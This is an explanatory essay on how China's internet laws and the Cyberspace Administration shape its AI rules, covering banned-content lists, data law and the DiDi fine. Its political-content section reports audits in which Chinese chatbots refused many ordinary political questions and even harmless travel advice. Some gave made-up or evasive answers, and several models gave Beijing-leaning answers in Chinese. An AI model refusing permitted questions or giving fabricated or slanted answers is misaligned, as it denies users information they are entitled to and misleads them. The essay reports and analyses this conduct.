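# How China's Internet Rules Shape Its AI Regulation, and How Far They Help Predict It

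## The laws, the agencies and the four kinds of risk

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates the technology through shorter rules on particular uses, such as recommendation feeds, deepfakes and chatbots, and builds those rules on internet laws that go back to 1994. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content, drafted most of the AI rules. The older laws overlap and address four main kinds of risk: political content, insecure data, addiction and economic harm. The term "digital-risk framework" covers both the laws and the risks. Its usefulness for predicting AI rules depends first on what the laws are, who writes them and how binding each one is.

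### Thirty years of internet law

The first layer is slightly older than the Chinese internet. On 18 February 1994 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *Computer Information System Security Protection Regulations of the People's Republic of China* (1994, translated by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy). China first connected to the international network on 20 April, according to the book chapter *Data Regulation with Chinese Characteristics* (2021). The regulations put the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, in charge of computer security. They introduced security grades for computer systems, required any organisation with an international connection to file with the provincial police, and gave operators 24 hours to report an incident. Filing in particular has lasted, and AI developers now file their algorithms with a government registry, according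 to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). The 1994 regulations also remain valid, as revised in 2011, according to China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Security Protection of Computer Information System of China* (2011).

In December 1997 the police ministry added the *Computer Information Network International Interconnection Security Protection Management Rules*. These contain an early list of nine kinds of banned online content. They also required network operators to register users, check what those users published and report violations within 24 hours. The chapter *Data Regulation with Chinese Characteristics* describes the rules of this period as covering hardware and not content. That is hard to reconcile with the list, or with the chapter's later account of the 1996 rules.

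The *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000) shifted responsibility to websites. Commercial sites needed a licence, and non-commercial ones had to file with the authorities. A site that found clearly banned material had to stop spreading it, keep the records and report it. The State Council also split supervision among the authorities for news, publishing, education, health, commerce, policing and state security, each within its own field. This split partly explains why later governments wanted a coordinator.

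All of this came from the executive. The legislature, the National People's Congress, passed the Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, and it took effect on 1 June 2017. In the translation from Georgetown University's CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the first article lists cyberspace sovereignty and national security among the law's purposes. Two more statutes followed in 2021. The Data Security Law covers data in general, including exports of data that the state classes as important. The Personal Information Protection Law sets out when companies may collect and use information about individuals.

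The Cybersecurity Law did not mention AI until amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. The changes include a new Article 20 on AI, higher fines and wider reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). The September 2025 draft had nothing on AI, Caixin Global reported in *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025). Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) attributes the new article to requests from legislators, local governments and the public. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft of a full AI law for submission, but the 2025 plan did not, Caixin Global notes.

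Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and supervision. It places no specific duty on any company. In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, a newspaper article translated by Cowhig (2026), Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing, argues that Article 20 wrote into statute the principle of giving development and security equal weight, which the CAC had already adopted in its rules on deepfakes and generative AI. If Zou is right, the principle entered statute about three years after it appeared in these lower-ranking rules.

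### Ranks, titles and drafts

Chinese rules differ a good deal in legal force. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* ranks the constitution first, then laws, then the State Council's administrative regulations, and finally local rules and departmental rules, which ministries and similar agencies issue. A lower rule may not contradict a higher one. Higher-ranking rules also take longer to make. According to NPC Observer, a site that follows the National People's Congress, a bill normally needs three readings there, typically over six to fourteen months. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, requires the premier to sign administrative regulations. Agencies can issue their own rules without either process, as they did with all three AI rules of 2022 and 2023.

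| In force | Instrument | Issued by | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 1994 | Computer-security regulation | State Council | Administrative regulation |
| Dec 1997 | Rules on international networking | Police ministry, with State Council approval | Ministry-issued rule |
| Sept 2000 | Internet information service measures | State Council | Administrative regulation |
| June 2017 | Cybersecurity Law | Legislature | Law |
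| Sept 2021 | Data Security Law | Legislature | Law |
| Nov 2021 | Personal Information Protection Law | Legislature | Law |
| March 2022 | Algorithm provisions | CAC and three other agencies | Departmental rule |
| Jan 2023 | Deep synthesis provisions | CAC and two ministries | Departmental rule |
| Aug 2023 | Generative AI measures | CAC with other agencies | Departmental rule |
| Jan 2026 | Cybersecurity Law amendments | Legislature | Law |

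The body that issued a text is a safer guide to its rank than the title. The "measures" of 2000 are a State Council decree, the 2023 "measures" on generative AI come from agencies, and NPC Observer notes that even a few statutes are called "measures".

Two kinds of document sit outside the ladder. Standards are technical specifications. Many are formally voluntary, but they matter because a duty to keep a service "secure" means little to an engineer until someone defines a test for it. Policy opinions and plans state intentions. An agency's opinion is not legally enforceable, but such documents can be good early signals of coming rules. In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee published an outline on building a law-based society. By Sheehan's account, it was the first party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. China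 had binding rules on both within two years.

Chinese regulations labelled "interim" can stay in force for decades. The State Council issued the *Interim Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on International Networking* (2024) in February 1996 and revised them in March 2024, and they are still interim. The label means that the text may change, but the rules are no less binding. The rules on generative AI and on AI companions are both labelled interim.

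A "draft for comment" is not legally binding. The Legislation Law requires the legislature to publish most bills for at least 30 days, and the State Council must normally publish its draft regulations too. The CAC usually allows 30 days for comment, but sometimes fewer. Its drafts can change a great deal before they are final. Sheehan, who analysed the April 2023 draft on generative AI, later added a note that the final version was "significantly less restrictive".

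### Who writes and enforces the rules

The CAC grew out of the party's propaganda system. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) gives the history. In May 2011 the State Council created a State Internet Information Office within its existing information office to coordinate the many agencies then policing websites. In February 2014 Xi Jinping, the party leader, chaired the first meeting of a new party leading group on cybersecurity, and the internet office merged with that group's staff. That August the State Council put the office in charge of online content, and the office took its present English name. A 2018 reorganisation upgraded the leading group to a party commission and listed the CAC directly under the Central Committee.

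The official phrase for this arrangement is "one institution with two nameplates". The same office fines companies under its state name and serves Xi's commission under its party name. Its director in 2022 was also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, interviewed by Kuo (2023) in *In a League of Its Own*, says this gives the CAC direct access to the leadership and more political weight than an ordinary ministry.

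It also makes the CAC less transparent. Ordinary regulators are supposed to publish a yearly rulemaking agenda, but DigiChina found that the CAC does not. The legal status of its rules is a little uncertain too. The CAC labels them departmental rules, but the Personal Information Protection Law refers to "CAC provisions" where a statute would normally say "departmental rules". Companies are unlikely to rely on that ambiguity. The missing agenda is a bigger problem for forecasters, who have to infer the CAC's plans from party documents and drafts.

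Despite Party backing, the young CAC struggled to rein in the propaganda department and the public security and industry ministries, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Creemers describes years of conflict with the police over data protection, during which few regulations got through, and says one purpose of the two 2021 statutes was to clarify who was responsible for what. The national CAC mainly sets rules and handles only the biggest enforcement cases, leaving most of the others to local offices of uneven competence.

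The Ministry of Public Security has handled online crime and network security since 1994. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecommunications and the technology industry, and a think tank under it has supplied the CAC with AI experts. Sheehan expects MIIT's role to grow as regulation moves from online content to industrial uses. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, had a seat on the 2014 leading group and has since gained influence over AI policy. The market regulator, which is responsible for competition and consumer protection, co-signed the algorithm provisions.

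TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is less visible than any of these. It works under the CAC's direct authority and turns the agency's general requirements into technical tests. A company's engineers may spend more time on its documents than on the rules.

### Four kinds of risk, and one word for two ideas

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the title of the 1994 regulation, in the name of the Cybersecurity Law and in the "algorithm security self-assessment" that AI developers must complete. English translators have to choose one meaning, which can mislead readers. A "security assessment" may largely test whether a chatbot will produce forbidden political content, though the English term suggests a check for hackers. Similarly, a Chinese official who calls for "AI safety" may not mean the dangers that a Western researcher would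 have in mind. Readers can tell which risks are meant from the list attached to the word.

Those risks fall roughly into four kinds, and the algorithm provisions of 2022 address each. The first is political content, meaning material that the party regards as a threat to its authority or to social stability. The provisions require platforms to intervene manually in lists of trending topics so that the lists reflect official priorities. The second is data security and privacy, which covers the theft, misuse or export of personal data and of data that matters to the state. The provisions let users delete the tags that a platform uses to personalise their feeds. The third is addiction, which covers designs that keep people, especially minors, online or spending. The provisions forbid algorithms that induce either behaviour. The fourth is economic harm, which includes unfair prices, bad working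 conditions and abuse of market power. The provisions protect delivery riders who work to schedules set by algorithms, after Chinese journalists and academics had documented how dangerous that work had become.

Outside analysts devised this grouping; no Chinese statute sets it out, and other analysts group the risks differently. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center sorted the concerns in the 2023 draft rules on generative AI into content control, discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation and privacy. His list omits addiction and labour, while discrimination and copyright do not clearly fit any of the four kinds used here. The four kinds are therefore useful for organising the rules, but a new rule that fits none of them may not be a break with the past.

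### How the laws interlock

Because the four kinds of risk overlap, the laws do too, and one company can violate several at once. DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing firm, was already under antitrust, labour and privacy scrutiny when it raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market in mid-2021. Two days later the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review. It then ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps for illegally collecting personal information. In 2022 it fined DiDi $1.2 billion under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

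DigiChina's account of the case points to a problem with forecasting from legal texts. The rules in force when the review began did not seem to cover a foreign share sale. About a week later, the CAC published draft rules that would cover such sales by companies holding data on more than a million people.

The texts also refer to one another. The 1997 rules name the 1994 regulation as their legal basis, and the 2000 measures refer the police to the 1997 rules for penalties. When the CAC drafted its rules on data exports in 2021, it cited all three of the later statutes. *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, treats the same three as the background to the AI rules. A new rule can therefore be short, because definitions, powers and punishments already exist elsewhere, and an agency that wants to act quickly can build on them.

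### The three AI rules and the continuity claim

The algorithm provisions, in force since March 2022, govern systems that choose what people see, set prices or schedule workers. They go back to a 2017 party campaign against the news apps of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, whose algorithms had partly taken over setting the public agenda. The provisions also created the algorithm registry, which both later rules use.

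The deep synthesis provisions took effect next, in January 2023. The technology company Tencent had promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a gentler name for deepfakes. The provisions require a label on AI-made or AI-altered media that might mislead the public. The CAC and its partners had finished them five days before ChatGPT appeared.

The generative AI measures, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services such as chatbots that produce text, images or sound for the public. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call them China's first binding regulation on generative AI. The deep synthesis provisions already covered much of the same material, but the new measures address training data in more detail.

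Daum and Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, discussed the draft of those measures in April 2023 on a podcast, The China Project's *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*. Daum argued that Chinese regulators are always dealing with "essentially the same problems just as new tech applies to them". He recalled Bill Clinton's remark that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall. Daum thinks Clinton had a point, though people quote the remark as a failed prediction, because the Jell-O keeps slipping and China keeps adding nails. China already had separate rules for livestreaming, comment sections, messaging apps and e-commerce, and was now adding one for generative AI, through which it was trying to "import all of its data regime and existing laws onto the new technology".

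Schaefer explained part of this by saying that Chinese internet regulation aims to put a responsible party behind every person and all content online. That principle led to real-name registration for phones and user accounts, then to identity chips for connected cars. The requirement that AI-made content carry a traceable mark extends the principle to AI.

The continuity claim is that Chinese AI rules mostly apply old internet concerns and tools to a new technology. This is a plausible reading of the rules that existed in 2023, but it is so loose that almost no evidence could disprove it, since a determined reader can classify nearly any concern as one about "social stability". To be useful for forecasting, the claim must be specific enough that new rules could show it to be wrong.

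The clearest evidence against the idea that China's AI regulation follows its internet rules would be a binding AI rule whose main duties have no counterpart in earlier internet law, such as a limit on a model's capabilities regardless of what it publishes or who uses it. Exempting AI companies from prohibitions that still bind other internet firms would also be evidence against it, as would another agency replacing the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as lead regulator. Sheehan doubted in 2023 that the CAC, whose core skill is online content, could keep its lead once regulation reached autonomous vehicles or frontier research.

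Some of the 2023 material already moves in that direction. The draft on generative AI set conditions for training data, including accuracy and objectivity, that were not in the deep synthesis provisions. It also made the provider of an AI tool liable as the producer of whatever the tool generates, whereas under the 2000 measures a website had to remove plainly illegal material once it found it. Daum and Schaefer discussed both changes and did not think they upset the larger pattern. That seems fair for liability, because the banned content is much the same and only the responsible party has changed. The training-data rules are a harder case because they govern how a company builds its product, before there is any content to censor.

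## Political content: from banned topics online to chatbot answers

The continuity claim is easiest to check for political content, because internet law and AI law both list banned material, and readers can compare the lists clause by clause. They are very similar, but there are bigger changes in who is responsible for banned content and how early in a product's development that responsibility begins.

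### The list of 2000 and its descendants

Article 15 of the *Internet Information Service Management Measures*, in DigiChina's translation, bars online services from producing, copying or spreading nine kinds of content, but doesn't define them. The ninth is open-ended, so any later statute that bans a kind of content extends the list without an amendment to the Measures.

Chinese drafters reuse this list freely. A State Council regulation on internet cafés, published in English by China Daily as *Regulations on Administration of Business Premises for Internet Access Services* (2015), contains most of the same items and also bans content that harms social ethics or national cultural traditions.

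The CAC issued the fullest version in December 2019 as its provisions on the online "content ecosystem", which took effect in March 2020. The provisions combined separate rules on livestreaming, news and chat groups into one system, according to The Star's *China's new Internet censorship rules outline direction for content* (2020). China Media Project (2020) compared the September draft with the final text and found little substantive change.

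The 2019 *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, quoted here from the English version by Hao (2019), sort content into three tiers. Article 6 bans eleven kinds of illegal content. Article 7 lists nine kinds of "adverse" content, usually called negative content, that producers must "prevent and resist", including clickbait, celebrity scandal, gore and improper comment on disasters. Article 5 encourages seven kinds, starting with material that promotes Xi Jinping Thought. Platforms must keep negative content out of prominent places such as home pages and trending lists, and the provisions encourage them to put the approved kinds there.

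Article 4 of the 2023 generative AI measures contains a shorter list. The table shows what happened to each clause from 2000 in the two later texts.

| 2000 measures, Article 15 | 2019 provisions | Generative AI measures, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opposing the constitution's basic principles | Same | No mention |
| 2. Endangering national security, leaking state secrets, subverting state power, damaging national unity | Same | Omits secrets; adds overturning the socialist system and inciting separatism |
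| 3. Harming national honour and interests | Same | "Image" in place of "honour" |
| 4. Inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination | Same | Same |
| 5. Undermining religious policy, spreading heresy or superstition | Same | No mention |
| 6. Spreading rumours, disturbing social order, undermining social stability | Adds economic order; omits "social stability" | "Fake and harmful information"; "social stability" returns |
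| 7. Obscenity, gambling, violence, horror, incitement to crime | Same | Obscenity and violence only |
| 8. Insulting or slandering others, harming their rights | Adds reputation and privacy | A separate clause, which adds image and personal information |
| 9. Other content that laws or administrative regulations prohibit | Same | Same |
| Absent | Adds insults to heroes and martyrs | No mention |
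| Absent | Adds terrorism and extremism | Same as 2019 |
| Absent | Adds nine kinds of negative content | No mention |
| Absent | Encourages Core Socialist Values | Requires them |

Some of the additions clearly come from other laws. Ge Chen, a law professor at Durham University, traces several in a chapter of a report on AI and free expression by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025). A 2018 statute on heroes and martyrs came before the 2019 clause. The ban on overthrowing the socialist system appears in Article 12 of the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, and the reference to the nation's "image" was already in the deep synthesis provisions. Much of the 2023 list is therefore closer to the Cybersecurity Law than to Article 15, although most of the subjects are the same.

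The omissions matter less than they seem to, because the items named in Article 4 are only examples. The Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), bars services from generating the named items "and other" content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. The measures of 2000 rank as an administrative regulation, so a chatbot that promotes a banned religious group or reveals a state secret still breaks the rules, even though Article 4 mentions neither.

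The last row of the table shows a real change. The Core Socialist Values are a party formula of twelve terms, including patriotism, harmony, freedom and the rule of law. The 2019 provisions describe them as the foundation of online governance, but only encourage producers to promote them. Article 4 of the generative AI measures requires providers and users to uphold them. How a regulator could test that is unclear. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) consider a similar duty in the algorithm provisions, to "actively transmit positive energy", too vague to enforce. In practice, the values probably give the CAC a broad justification for acting, while the list of banned content and the technical tests based on it mostly determine what chatbots can say.

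A new Chinese rule on any service that produces text or images will almost certainly include some version of the list, so forecasters can learn little from its presence about how strict the rule will be.

### When the provider becomes the speaker

In 2000, websites often carried other people's words and had to act only on clearly illegal material that they found. The 2019 provisions also required platforms to review posts before release and inspect content in real time, but still distinguished the producer of a post from the platform that carried it. When a user posted something illegal, the platform had to remove it and could warn the user or close the account.

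A chatbot's answer has no human author to warn, so Article 9 of the generative AI measures makes the provider responsible as the content's "producer", in AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The 2019 provisions also define "producer" and give producers duties. A chatbot company therefore probably has to resist negative content as well as illegal content, even though Article 4 of the measures does not mention clickbait or gossip. Chen reads the two sets of rules together in this way.

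The provider also keeps the duties of a platform. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and report it. It must then correct the model, for example through further training. The rules for websites have no equivalent of this last duty. It is needed because, even after the provider removes a forbidden answer, the model can give it to the next user in different words.

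The measures count a company that offers its model to other firms through a programming interface as a provider, so a developer cannot escape this responsibility by leaving the consumer app to someone else. They do not apply to a company or university that uses a model without offering it to the mainland public. Users also have duties, because Article 4 covers the "use" of a service as well as its provision, and providers must report users who use it to break the law.

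The duty also covers training. Article 7 requires companies to use data from lawful sources and take effective steps to improve its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Inspectors can ask a company to explain where its data came from and how its staff labelled it. Chen concludes that developers must exclude politically sensitive material from the start, and calls the result "preemptive censorship".

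That goes a little beyond the text of Article 7, which does not mention politics and asks for diverse data. A technical standard is more explicit. Qi's *AI in Chains* reported in late 2023 that a draft required providers to blacklist any dataset with more than 5 per cent illegal or harmful information. Enforcement has since taken a similar approach. During a 2025 CAC campaign against AI abuses, officials reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set rules for collecting web pages, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

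Qi expected these duties to hold the industry back because filtering would narrow the training data and weaken the models, liability would overburden small firms, and users would stay away for fear of generating something illegal. The broad prediction proved wrong little more than a year later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Singer and Sheehan place at the global frontier. Heavy political filtering is evidently compatible with strong general ability, though R1's success does not show how much compliance burdened smaller firms.

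### How Chinese models answer political questions

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is by Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton, published in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They tested nine models. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The five American models were two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

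The 145 questions were all about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu drew them from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and in English, but asked Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

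The results on accuracy are less clear-cut. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models in this part of the test. BaiChuan, at about 8 per cent, was within the foreign range. In their supplementary regression, BaiChuan and ChatGLM are only two or three percentage points above GPT-3.5, which is within the margin of error, while Ernie Bot is almost 12 points above it. Three of the four Chinese models thus refuse frequently, and two have a high rate of completely inaccurate answers.

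Some wrong answers disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him that way. Others left out the main point, such as an answer on internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. A few were made up, including one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

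BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, followed by questions about ethnic issues and then protests and association. It rarely refused questions about leaders, policies or historical events, and the other Chinese models behaved similarly. Questions on closely related topics can differ in sensitivity. Pan and Xu classed a question about the 2019 content provisions as less sensitive, but did not do the same for a question about removing content that conflicts with "socialist core values".

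These rates describe particular models from 2023 and early 2025 and are not estimates for the models Chinese companies sell now. They may also understate what users encountered at the time, because Pan and Xu used programming interfaces, while the consumer version of Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history.

### Regulation or training data?

A Chinese model might avoid a subject because its developer obeyed the law, or because it was trained on text from a Chinese internet where censors had already removed the subject. The difference matters for prediction because a new rule could quickly change a developer's choices but would only slowly change decades of accumulated text.

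Pan and Xu compare refusals in the two languages to separate these explanations. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because what a model learns from text in one language can affect its answers in another.

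The Chinese and foreign models behaved much more alike on thirty less sensitive questions, about subjects such as Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. These questions provide a better test because general weakness in the Chinese models, or a different commercial market, would have produced a gap here too. Pan and Xu chose the thirty by their own judgement and then checked that the Chinese search engine Baidu returned information on them.

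The refusal rates point more strongly towards regulation than the inaccuracy rates do. A model whose training data did not include Liu Xiaobo's name will tend to make up an answer, which could explain the answer about a Japanese scientist. An apology and a refusal are more likely to come from deliberate tuning or an added filter.

Timing is weaker evidence. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only one whose tested version came out before the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023. But it is only one model, and it came from a university, which may explain just as well why it refused least. Pan and Xu say their study is observational and cannot prove that regulation caused the difference.

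Training data also influences chatbots from companies that no Chinese regulator supervises. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six linked studies. The researchers searched open collections of training text for state-coordinated media, ran pretraining experiments and then audited commercial models. They found that questions in Chinese produced more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same questions in English. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune that the models with this tilt included GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

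A wider comparison across countries found that chatbot answers in the languages of places with less media freedom were more favourable to governments. This is a correlation, and the researchers wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, that none of the six studies could prove the claim alone.

The two projects' findings are compatible because they measured different things. GPT-4o answered every one of Pan and Xu's questions, but in the *Nature* work its Chinese answers leaned towards Beijing. State-controlled media seems to affect the tone of answers, even those from foreign models, while legal duties better explain refusals. A forecaster who expects looser rules should therefore look for fewer refusals first, without assuming that the pro-Beijing tone will also disappear.

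### One user at a time

In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan suggested that regulators might tolerate some chatbot mistakes because each reply goes to a single user, whereas a viral post reaches a mass audience. If a model gives one person a forbidden view on Taiwan or Tiananmen, the party's control of public debate is not in danger. They wrote that this "could" explain a slight easing over the previous two years, but cited no official who says so.

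Other parts of Chinese law do treat reach as a measure of harm. Chen describes a judicial interpretation under which online defamation becomes serious enough for criminal liability once it has more than 5,000 views or 500 shares. The generative AI measures require filing and security assessment only for services with public-opinion or mobilisation capacity, and don't apply to models that the public cannot use. Singer and Sheehan report that when CAC teams audited chatbots, they looked for high rates of acceptable answers to sensitive questions. This implies that the regulator expected some failures.

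But Singer and Sheehan also give another explanation for the easing, which is that Chinese officials appear increasingly confident that companies can control their models. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and the total had reached 611 by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia. Faster approval is equally consistent with officials having stopped worrying about chatbots and with chatbots having become better at refusing.

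Pan and Xu's results mildly favour the second explanation. DeepSeek's 2025 model refused about as often as Ernie Bot had in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a general relaxation, although two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend. DeepSeek's model also refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A developer confident that the authorities would forgive private slips would have little reason for such caution. The 2025 campaign also supports the second explanation, since it led companies to improve their blocking of political content.

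Chatbots also differ less from social media than they seem to. Each reply goes to one person, but the same model may answer the same question for millions, so a consistent error on Taiwan could reach a large audience without anyone sharing it. However, chatbots lack the feature of social media that helps people organise, a common place where users can see and respond to one another.

Singer and Sheehan's argument is most useful for explaining how much error the CAC will accept. It gives little reason to expect the CAC to ban fewer subjects, because Article 4 makes no exception for private conversations and its prohibitions apply no matter how many people see an answer. Their case would be much stronger if a future rule set a lower standard for private chats than for public posts. The argument also implies that the CAC would look more closely at chatbots that join group conversations or publish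 directly to social media.

### The official reasons and the free-expression critique

The government explained its reasons for the generative AI measures in an official question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. It said the technology had brought opportunities, but also false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems and bias. It also quoted Xi's instruction to value the development of general AI and guard against its risks, and presented the measures as a way of carrying out existing statutes. The text mentions national security and the public interest in a general formula, but its passage on specific problems does not mention subversion or separatism, which are among the first items in the measures' list.

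Chen thinks the main purpose is political. Article 35 of China's constitution protects freedom of speech, but Chen finds no Chinese judgment that has cited or interpreted that right. Terms such as "rumour" and "social morality" have no firm limits, and a company or user who disagrees with an official reading cannot appeal to an independent body. Chen also says the authorities act quickly against false claims that embarrass the government but often tolerate those that support nationalist opinion. Chen argues that applying the same standards to training data and model design removes both lawful and unlawful speech before anyone asks a question.

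Much of Chen's evidence on enforcement comes from older cases about posts and articles, so it supports the claim about AI mainly by analogy. The audits provide some of the missing evidence on AI. They also expose a conflict within the measures. Article 4 requires providers to make their output more accurate and reliable, and false information was the first problem named in the official explanation. If preventing falsehood were the overriding aim, regulators would have reason to object when a model misidentifies Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist. But the CAC's published account of its 2025 campaign, as quoted by Pan and Xu, praises companies for blocking political and pornographic material more accurately.

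## Data security and privacy: from platforms to training data

The training-data duties in the generative AI measures also rest on data law. That law is meant to protect people from companies that collect too much data about them and from criminals who steal or trade it, and to protect the state from leaks and from foreign governments that want data about China. A chatbot company that stores millions of conversations has to satisfy both aims.

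*Data Regulation with Chinese Characteristics* describes data rules in any country as a balance between the interests of firms, consumers and the state, with the state arguably the strongest of the three. It contrasts the European Union, which treats personal data protection as a fundamental right, with China, whose Cybersecurity Law puts national security first.

### Grades of data, consent and exports

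The Data Security Law covers any record of information, on paper or in electronic form. Article 21 grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that altering, leaking or misusing it would cause (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The highest grade, core data, concerns national security, the "lifelines" of the economy and major public interests. The next grade is "important data", which the law does not define. Ministries and regions draw up their own catalogues of it, so a company cannot tell from the statute alone whether its data counts as important.

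A company that handles important data must name the people responsible for data security, assess the risks periodically and report the results to its regulator. The state can also review any data handling that may affect national security, and under Article 24 its decision is final.

The Personal Information Protection Law governs information about identifiable people. To process this information, a company needs the person's consent or one of a few other grounds, such as carrying out a contract or a legal duty (Article 13, in China Justice Observer, *Personal Information Protection Law of China*, 2021). These grounds do not include "legitimate interests", which companies in Europe often use to justify training AI, so Chinese developers depend more on consent. People can withdraw their consent, and a new purpose requires new consent. Sensitive information, which includes health, finances,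 faces, location and anything about a child under 14, requires "separate consent", which a company cannot obtain through a line in its general terms.

Both laws restrict data exports. Important data needs a CAC security assessment before it leaves the mainland. Personal information may need an assessment, a standard contract or a certificate, depending on how much a company sends and how sensitive it is. The CAC relaxed these rules in March 2024. Most companies that export non-sensitive personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year now need none of the three, and a company may assume that its data is not "important" unless an authority has told it, or announced publicly, that it is. Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police still requires official approval, and violations carry fines of up to 5 million yuan.

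State bodies must also follow the privacy law, with some exceptions. They can process people's information without telling them if giving notice would hinder official duties (Prighter, *Article 35*, 2025). Linklaters notes another exception, for official statistics and archives. Under the Data Security Law, the police and state security agencies can obtain data from companies for national security or criminal investigations. They must follow "strict approval procedures", but the law does not mention a court. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. If a state body neglects its own data security, the law punishes the officials responsible but sets no fine for the agency.

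### The DiDi case

The DiDi case involved both aims. *Unpacking the DiDi Decision*, published by DigiChina, says the company listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021 although regulators had reportedly warned it to wait. On 4 July, two days after opening its review, the CAC barred DiDi from registering new users, according to China Briefing's *How Did Didi Run Afoul of China's Cybersecurity Regulators?* DiDi had to take down 25 apps during the investigation, Greig reported for Recorded Future News. Its share price fell sharply, and it left the New York exchange in 2022.

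On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan, and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. The announcement was brief, but an official gave more detail in a question-and-answer text, which Webster (2022) translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses*. The CAC found sixteen violations, the earliest from June 2015. DiDi had taken about 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, 8.3 billion records of clipboard contents and installed apps, and 107 million facial-recognition records. It had also collected passengers' ages, occupations, family relationships and home and work addresses, recorded precise locations while its app ran in the background, and stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text.

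The CAC counted 64.7 billion illegally handled records. About 83 per cent came from DiDi's analysis of where passengers intended to travel, which it had not clearly disclosed to them. Most of the records were therefore DiDi's inferences about its users. This matters for AI because a chatbot company can infer a great deal about a user from a conversation.

The DiDi case began as a national security review, but only the privacy law allowed a fine that large. Fixed fines under the Data Security Law stop at 10 million yuan, while the privacy law allows fines of up to 5 per cent of annual revenue. DiDi's fine was more than 4 per cent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). The CAC said it had found data handling that seriously affected national security, but it withheld those findings. Neither text mentioned the New York listing.

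The DiDi case shows what the CAC can do, but it was not typical. The official called the penalty "special and different from regular administrative punishment", partly because DiDi had defied instructions and pretended to comply. According to Mayer Brown (2022), it was the largest fine for a data-protection breach anywhere at the time. Future cases are more likely to repeat the order of events than the size of the fine. The CAC stopped the company's growth within days and fined it a year later. DiDi could not register new users for eighteen months, until January 2023, which may have hurt it more than the fine.

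### Protection from companies and protection from the state

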